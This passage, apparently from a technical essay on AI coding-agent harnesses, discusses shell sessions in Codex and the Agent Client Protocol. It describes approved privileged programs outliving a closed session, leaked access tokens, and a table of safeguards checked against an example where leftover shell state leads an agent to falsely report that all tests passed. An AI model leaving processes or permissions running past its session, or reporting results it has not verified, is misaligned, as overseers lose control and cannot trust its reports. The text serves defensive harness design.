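The approved program keeps running with its extra permissions, and nobody can cancel it through the session, which no longer exists. In the version that OpenAI merged on 5 March 2026, closing the session stops the workers and kills the programs they started, and an automated test checks this. The change also closes Codex's own copy of the connection to the escalation server as soon as the shell has started, so that unrelated programs don't inherit it. The case shows how easily designers can miss this problem, but it isn't evidence of harm, because OpenAI found the fault before merging the code and the change didn't yet switch long-lived sessions to the new mechanism.

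In the Agent Client Protocol, `terminal/kill` stops a command but keeps the terminal, so the agent can still read the last output and the exit status. `terminal/release` kills the command if it is still running and frees the terminal's resources. When a command exceeds its time limit, the agent is supposed to kill it, request the output, and then release the terminal. The model then receives the output that Anthropic's sample code would have discarded.

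Other permissions need similar treatment. If a user chose "always allow" for a command in one session, the harness should ask again in the next. An access token is harder to withdraw because any program started from the shell may have copied it, and deleting the shell variable that holds it doesn't affect those copies. The harness has to revoke the token at the service that issued it or use short-lived tokens.

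### The measures applied to the pytest example

The table assumes that one agent does both tasks and that each measure is used alone. "Prevented" means call 30 would have run all 240 tests on the local database. "Revealed" means the agent would have received an error or a direct description of the problem before it reported to the user.

| Measure | Effect on the false report | Reason |
|---|---|---|
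| Directory and variables as parameters, new process for each call | Prevented | The function is gone, and the request names `/work/shop` and the local database |
| The same parameters applied to the old shell | Revealed | The function looks for `/work/shop/tests/quick`, which doesn't exist, and pytest returns an error |
| New session for each task | Prevented | The shipping task starts in a new shell, provided the harness treats it as a new task |
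| New session for each subagent | Neither | The agent didn't use a subagent |
| Restart at each handover between agents | Neither | There was no handover |
| Restart after every tenth call | Neither | The agent repeats the set-up while it is still working on the refund bug |
| Restart before consequential commands | Prevented only if the list includes the final test run | Most lists would cover deployments and deletions |
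| Cleaning from within | Prevented only if the agent or harness removes all three pieces of state | Nothing in this example blocks the cleaning commands |
| Container with access to staging | Neither | The same 12 tests run and pass |
| Anthropic's sample audit log | Neither | The entry contains `pytest` and `12 passed` |
| State listings kept in a log | Neither, but they would explain it afterwards | Nobody reads the log before the agent reports |
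| Current directory with each result | A clue only | The agent sees `billing` but not the function or the database |
| Names of changed variables and functions with each result | Revealed | The result lists `DATABASE_URL` and the `pytest` function |
| Program's real command line with each result | Revealed | It ends in `tests/quick` |
| Ending processes and permissions with the session | Neither | The session was still open at call 30 |
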